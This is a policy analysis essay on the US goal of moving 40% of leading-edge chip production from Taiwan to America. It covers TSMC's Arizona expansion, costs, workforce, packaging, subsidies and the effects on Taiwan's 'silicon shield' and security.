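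American demand might well be below those limits if it means the chips in the phones, computers and data centres that Americans use. But Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom are among TSMC's main customers and sell all over the world, so demand might exceed the limits if it means all the chips that American companies order. Using the first definition, the US could plausibly reach 40% around 2030. Doing so by January 2029, with two TSMC fabs and whatever Intel and Samsung can add, would take considerable luck.

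Growing demand also makes the goal harder to meet. Zhang said that TSMC's customers, mostly American, earned over $350 billion in revenue from its chips in 2025 and would earn more than $1 trillion within four years. Revenue can grow faster than demand for wafers because AI processors are expensive. But even if American demand for wafers only doubled, the US would have to double its output to keep its current share.

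Under a strict definition of "leading-edge", none of these versions of the goal could be met in the current term. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that TSMC's top customers should have largely moved to 2 nanometres by about 2028. The two Arizona fabs that will be running by then make 4- and 3-nanometre chips.

### Cost, workers and packaging

The usual objection to making chips in America is cost. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that chips from Arizona might cost at least 50% more than chips from Taiwan. TSMC said soon afterwards that a fab's building and facilities could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan, a figure that excludes the machines, which should cost about the same anywhere. Both estimates came before the first Arizona fab had made any chips. In July 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said AMD was paying between 5% and 20% more for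 chips from Arizona.

The Arizona business also reported its first profit that year. A 20% wafer premium is small relative to the price of an AI processor, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so cost alone is unlikely to stop TSMC from filling these fabs. Cost would be a much bigger obstacle to moving cheaper chips, which is another reason to doubt that 40% of *all* production will ever leave Taiwan.

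Workers may be harder to find than money. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged TSMC's overseas fabs a success, but found that 87% of the company's 83,000 employees, or about 72,000 people, were in Taiwan, along with over 90% of its capacity. TSMC expects the finished Arizona site to have more than 18,000 on-site staff. If its Taiwanese workforce stayed the same size, Arizona would have a fifth of the combined total, the same share as in the ministry's capacity forecast for 2036. TSMC sent many of its first American recruits to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training, which would be difficult to do for thousands of people a year.

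The evidence on suppliers is thinner. Industry observers quoted in *台灣晶片產業再成川普談話焦點* (李, 2026) argued that advanced fabs need equipment makers, materials companies and experienced staff close by, and that political slogans and tariffs can't produce these quickly, but they gave no numbers. The industrial gas companies Linde and Air Liquide have already come, with long-term agreements to supply the Phoenix site. Both are multinationals, though, whereas the smaller Taiwanese chemical firms need the industrial parks that the trade agreement promises.

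Packaging is the most serious gap. TSMC has one advanced packaging plant under construction in Arizona and another planned, but it has not published an opening date for either. In October 2024 it also agreed to work with Amkor, an American company that plans to package chips from the Phoenix fabs in nearby Peoria. Until enough of this capacity opens, many of the AI processors fabricated in Arizona will have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

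Meanwhile, TSMC is adding packaging capacity in Taiwan. It will lead the second phase of a 90-hectare site in Chiayi, where two more facilities and infrastructure are due by 2031, according to Qin and Yang in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*. The US could therefore gain share in fabs while still depending on Taiwan for finished AI processors. Lutnick's original wording covered the entire supply chain, which includes packaging.

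### How much of the expansion is due to the deal

At most $100 billion of TSMC's $265 billion, or 38%, can be a result of the January memorandum, because TSMC had already announced the other $165 billion when the two sides signed it. Trump's tariff policy as a whole could account for as much as $200 billion, because TSMC's March 2025 pledge also came after he had threatened to tax imported chips.

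TSMC and Taiwan's government said that the March 2025 pledge came from customer demand, not pressure from Trump, Fortune (2025) reported. Kung said in October 2026 that Taiwanese companies were investing in the US to be close to the market, according to 台灣大紀元's *經長：台商為貼近市場赴美投資 盼未來10年能定義市場*. TSMC and the government have reasons to play down American pressure, and Trump has reasons to exaggerate it.

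TSMC is expanding in both Taiwan and Arizona, which is the best evidence that demand is driving its expansion. A company only trying to avoid a tariff would shift production from Taiwan to Arizona and keep its total about the same. On the day of the July announcement, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to more than 40%. With orders growing at that rate, it would have needed new fabs somewhere.

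Demand doesn't explain why so many of TSMC's new plants are in Phoenix. One reason is that some customers want a second source outside Taiwan. The tariff threat is probably another, since the deal lets TSMC import more chips duty-free for each unit of capacity it builds in the US. It is hard to tell how much each contributed.

President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, before Lutnick set his goal. ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) notes that TSMC began building in Arizona under Biden and that the Act helped pay for it. The Commerce Department awarded the company up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. The grants were about 10% of the $65 billion plan they supported, but they are only 2.5% of the current one. Gina Raimondo, who was Commerce Secretary at the time of the award, said after the December ceremony that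 she was glad the administration was building on the Act and not repealing it.

TSMC probably gets less from the Act's grants than from its tax credit for chip plants, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of the qualifying investment. On a $20 billion fab, the credit would be $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. Under the 2022 Act, a project must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, and Congress kept that deadline when it raised the rate. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab four weeks before the deadline.

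## What the goal would mean for Taiwan's security

Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip industry helps protect them from a Chinese invasion, so they judge Lutnick's goal by its effect on security as well as trade. They call this protection the silicon shield. The term covers both the claim that China won't attack because its factories need Taiwan's chips and the claim that the United States would help defend the island because American companies need them too.

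In an autumn 2025 Asia Times article, Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, traced the term to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison. Addison compared Taiwan's electronics to Kuwait's oil. The US had fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991, and he expected it to defend Taiwan for a similar reason. Roy calls the claim about China an updated version of the theory. He says China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan and that a war would cut off that supply.

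If TSMC builds fabs in Arizona and closes none in Taiwan, China will need Taiwan's chips as much as before, but the United States will need them less. The security argument against Lutnick's goal is therefore mostly that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan. That would also affect China's decision, since China is less likely to attack if it expects to fight the United States.

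### Whether chips deter Beijing

Roy doubts that chips would decide whether China goes to war. He thinks it would fight, whatever the economic cost, if its leaders believed that Taiwan was moving towards permanent separation. His main evidence is Hong Kong. In the early 1980s many observers expected China to let Britain keep running Hong Kong because the territory made so much money. China took it back in 1997 anyway, and from 2020 it dismantled Hong Kong's civil liberties at some risk to the economy. This supports Roy only in part, because Beijing put sovereignty ahead of profit but did not have to fight a war to do so.

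Sherry Hsiao makes a similar argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. She writes that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the AI boom and that Chinese regulators are now considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips. If China stops relying on Taiwan's chips, this half of the shield will weaken regardless of how much chipmaking moves to Arizona.

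Taiwan's chips could even invite an attack. Roy describes a counter-theory in which Beijing seizes the island to secure advanced chips for itself, deny them to the US, or both. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that China would gain little by capturing the fabs, because TSMC's most advanced production lines need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as well as Japanese chemicals and foreign design software. They think this network of suppliers is the real deterrent.

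Their argument doesn't cover an attack meant to deny chips to the US, because China could do that by destroying or blockading Taiwan's fabs. Fabs in the US would reduce what China could gain from such an attack, so Lutnick's goal might make Taiwan slightly safer in this respect.

### Whether American fabs would weaken US support

The fear that Washington would lose interest in Taiwan depends on three premises:

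1. The US would defend Taiwan partly because it needs Taiwan's chips.
2. Fabs in the US reduce that need.
3. No new reason to support Taiwan develops in its place.

Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, suggested in August 2023 that the US should abandon Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips. The best objection to this view is that Washington also has strategic reasons to defend Taiwan, which don't depend on where TSMC builds. Roy writes that annexing Taiwan would expand China's economy and military reach, put American allies at risk of Chinese domination, and push neutral governments towards Beijing.

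But Roy also doubts that Trump's White House sees Taiwan this way. Trump has accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip business and free-riding on American protection. If he values Taiwan only for its chips, he can try to secure them by building fabs in the United States, without defending Taiwan. Chips are probably most persuasive as an additional reason for a president who already wants to help Taiwan.

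American fabs reduce the need for Taiwan's chips, though perhaps by less than the 40% goal suggests. In the earlier example, meeting 40% of American demand cuts imports from 60 units to 36. But if demand doubles to 120, American plants make 48 and imports rise to 72, more than the original 60. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects US production to lag behind rising demand and most advanced chips to keep coming from Taiwan. In *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official, calls Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. He also warned against underinvesting in the island's defence.

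The American fabs would depend on Taiwan for new manufacturing processes, and for advanced packaging until enough packaging plants open in Arizona. American AI companies also buy much more than chips from Taiwan. By Hsiao's count, Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 Taiwanese supply chain partners.

If a crisis cut off chips from Taiwan after the 40% goal was met, the US government would lose about 60% of the country's supply of the newest chips, but it could ration the rest and supply weapons makers and essential services first. Without the American fabs, it would have little to ration. The fabs could therefore make it easier for the United States to abandon Taiwan, even while American companies still bought most of their chips there.

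Closer economic ties might give Washington a new reason to support Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that joint work on AI chips, backed by large investments, could strengthen Taiwan's silicon shield. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, accepts much of this argument but opposes going to war over TSMC's plants. He worries that the Arizona investment will give the US a "sizable economic interest" in protecting Taiwan.

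Taiwan's government is trying to build that interest. In November 2026, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Taiwan was an "indispensable" partner in America's AI competition with China. The State Department replied by praising Taiwan as a trading partner and welcoming TSMC's investment, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). That reply is well short of a promise to defend Taiwan. The State Department also lists Taiwan as only a "Non-Signatory Participant" in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip supply chains with 25 signatories.

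The weakness in this argument is that the Arizona fabs would still be in Arizona after an invasion. The US would lose the use of them only if they couldn't run without TSMC's engineers, research and packaging in Taiwan. The investment gives Washington a stake in Taiwan only while the fabs depend on the island, and Lutnick wants to end that dependence. In January 2029, with two or three Arizona fabs running, most of that dependence will remain. The risk to Taiwan is greater in the 2030s, especially if packaging and research move too.

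### Lutnick's argument for a more even split

Lutnick argues that moving production would make Taiwan safer. In the September 2025 interview where he proposed the 50-50 split, he asked, if Taiwan had 95% of production, "how am I going to get it to protect you?" Roy takes him to mean that US forces couldn't intervene if a Chinese attack cut off America's chips. According to the Ars Technica report *Taiwan pressured to move 50% of chip production to US*, Lutnick wanted Taiwan to help the US reach "reasonable self-sufficiency" and suggested "some kind of security guarantee" in return. In *Has Lutnick signalled the end of Taiwan's 'silicon shield' against Beijing?*, Chung describes the same interview as a warning that Washington couldn't guarantee Taiwan's defence unless a significant share of production moved.

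Roy calls Lutnick's argument disingenuous. An F-35 fighter takes 18 months to build, a Tomahawk missile two years and a destroyer five, so a chip shortage would delay new weapons but wouldn't stop US forces from using the ones they have. He is right about the first weeks of a war. The argument works better for a long war, in which the US would have to replace the weapons it used, or for a blockade, in which Beijing could use the economic damage to pressure Washington into giving up. In either case, the US could hold out longer if it made some of its own chips.

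The silicon shield is about the US's willingness to defend Taiwan, while Lutnick is talking about its ability to do so. Building fabs in the US may well increase that ability but reduce the willingness, which would leave Taiwan worse off unless the US also commits itself to act.

The published terms of the January deal contain no such commitment. Reuters' *US backs Taiwan in move likely to anger China* (2026) lists tariffs, investment and credit. Cheng said in October 2025 that the negotiators hadn't discussed moving half of production, according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). On the day of the signing, Lutnick told CNBC that Taiwan needed to "keep our president happy" because "our president is the key to protecting their country", Reuters reported. By this account, Taiwan gets Trump's goodwill, which he can withdraw and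 his successor need not share.

Taiwan and the US agreed their biggest arms deal a month before their trade deal, according to Semafor's *US, Taiwan agree trade deal in boost to semiconductor industry* (2026). But Roy notes that Trump had previously held back a $400 million military aid package, reportedly to get a better trade deal with Beijing.

### The hollowing-out dispute

Taiwan's opposition accuses the government of giving the chip industry away. Roy writes that when TSMC first went to Phoenix, Kuomintang politicians said the company would become "USMC". Former president Ma Ying-jeou called the March 2025 pledge a "protection fee" paid to Washington. Both the government and the opposition oppose moving half of Taiwan's production, so they disagree mainly about whether TSMC's American expansion amounts to doing that.

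Five days after Taiwan and the United States signed the deal, Cheng called it an extension of Taiwan's industry abroad, "not supply-chain relocation", and said the two sides would build a high-tech supply chain for "the democratic camp" (Lee and Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan says it will lead 'democratic' high-tech supply chain with US*). She had already said that the government supports companies in "keeping their roots in Taiwan" and investing more at home (Bloomberg, 2026, *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad*).

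Taiwan's chip industry has not been hollowed out in the sense of producing less. Raymond Greene, the top US envoy in Taipei, said in July 2026 that Taiwan's semiconductor output was about NT$4.3 trillion in 2023 and was projected to reach NT$8.4 trillion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. Output would nearly double in three years, although high prices for AI chips probably account for part of the rise.

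The critics' better argument is that Taiwan could lose expertise before it loses production. Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, cited by TrendForce, warned that if core engineers and research move abroad, the island could lose its ability to solve production problems on the spot. Tseng Hsien-ying, a former TSMC engineer on Taipei's city council, predicted in October that losses of money, staff, technology and orders could weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" within two to five years, according to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Two years looks too short, because TSMC will have only two Arizona fabs in volume production by late 2028.

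### Keeping the newest processes in Taiwan

When TSMC announced its July expansion, Taiwan's Cabinet promised to keep the largest production capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete industrial ecosystem on the island, CNA reported. The technology promise relies on a rule known as N-2, which requires TSMC's overseas plants to stay two generations behind its technology in Taiwan. The previous rule, N-1, required a gap of one generation. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* estimates that the new gap could be two years or four, depending on how officials count generations. Counting is difficult because TSMC now sells several versions of its newest processes at once, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* says it is unclear which version the government would treat as the flagship.

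The government can enforce the rule through its power to approve TSMC's foreign investments. The economy ministry has approved $44 billion of TSMC's investments in the United States since December 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is 17% of the $265 billion plan, so TSMC presumably still needs the ministry's approval for most of it.

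Trump has said the fifth Arizona fab will make A14 chips, but the rule could delay production there. If Taiwan starts A14 production in 2028 as planned, a two-year gap would let Arizona follow in 2030, about when that fab could be ready. A four-year gap would make Arizona wait until 2032.

The problem will arise sooner at the third fab, where TSMC plans to make 2- and 1.6-nanometre chips from 2029. Taiwan should already be making A14 by then. If officials don't count TSMC's smaller upgrades as generations, the 1.6-nanometre process would be only one generation behind A14, and they would have to grant an exception or make TSMC wait.

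The Cabinet's July promise to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan is easier to meet than the rule. The Cabinet could keep that promise even if Arizona's plants were only one generation behind Taiwan's.

Even a strict two-generation gap would protect TSMC's commercial lead better than it would protect the silicon shield. The 4-nanometre Arizona fab is already two generations behind TSMC's newest process in Taiwan, yet it makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. Chips that old would still be very useful to the US in a war.

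### Beijing's response and Taiwanese opinion

Chinese officials attacked the deal in much the same terms as Taiwan's opposition. The day before the signing, Zhu Fenglian of China's Taiwan Affairs Office called it "economic plunder" and said the US was treating Taiwan as a pawn (translated in Taiwan Security Monitor's *The Democratic Progressive Party authorities' catering to the United States' economic plundering*). A week later, her colleague Peng Qing'en accused the US of trying to "hollow out" Taiwan's industries and called moving 40% of the chip supply chain a major risk (translated in Taiwan Security Monitor's *The "consensus" reached in U.S.–Taiwan trade negotiations is a letter of capitulation*).

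These statements are poor evidence of what China's leaders think. Beijing might be expected to welcome the chips' departure if they were deterring it, but its statements also serve to turn Taiwanese opinion against the US. Roy describes Chinese propaganda as promoting doubts about America and the idea that unification is inevitable.

Polls show that the Taiwanese public is divided over whether the chip industry would lead the US to intervene. In a 2023 survey, 44.6% of respondents agreed that the industry could prompt the US to send forces, while 47.9% did not, according to Taipei Times (2023). In a February 2025 poll, 62.5% agreed that it would prompt the US and other Western countries to intervene, Taipei Times reported. The questions differed, so belief in the shield may have grown by less than the gap between the two results. In the 2025 poll, 84.8% also said the government should not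 let TSMC transfer its 2-nanometre process to the US under pressure from Trump. TSMC now plans to use that process in Arizona.

The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States* reports a March 2025 poll in which most Taiwanese thought making advanced chips in the US weakened the shield. Yet Taiwan News reported a survey the same month in which 43.8% supported TSMC's American investment and 42.8% opposed it. Some people apparently think the investment weakens the shield but support it anyway, perhaps because they consider refusing Trump more dangerous.

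Surveys by Wen-Chin Wu of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, found that over half of respondents expected the US to use force to defend Taiwan. That share had fallen by about ten percentage points after Trump's election, according to Stanford APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*. Fewer than half considered the US credible. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* attributes some of the lost trust to Washington's forceful push for American fabs. If so, most of the damage probably came before the January deal. Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate*, based on an April 2026 survey of 1,195 Taiwanese voters, found support for the US relatively stable since the previous year.
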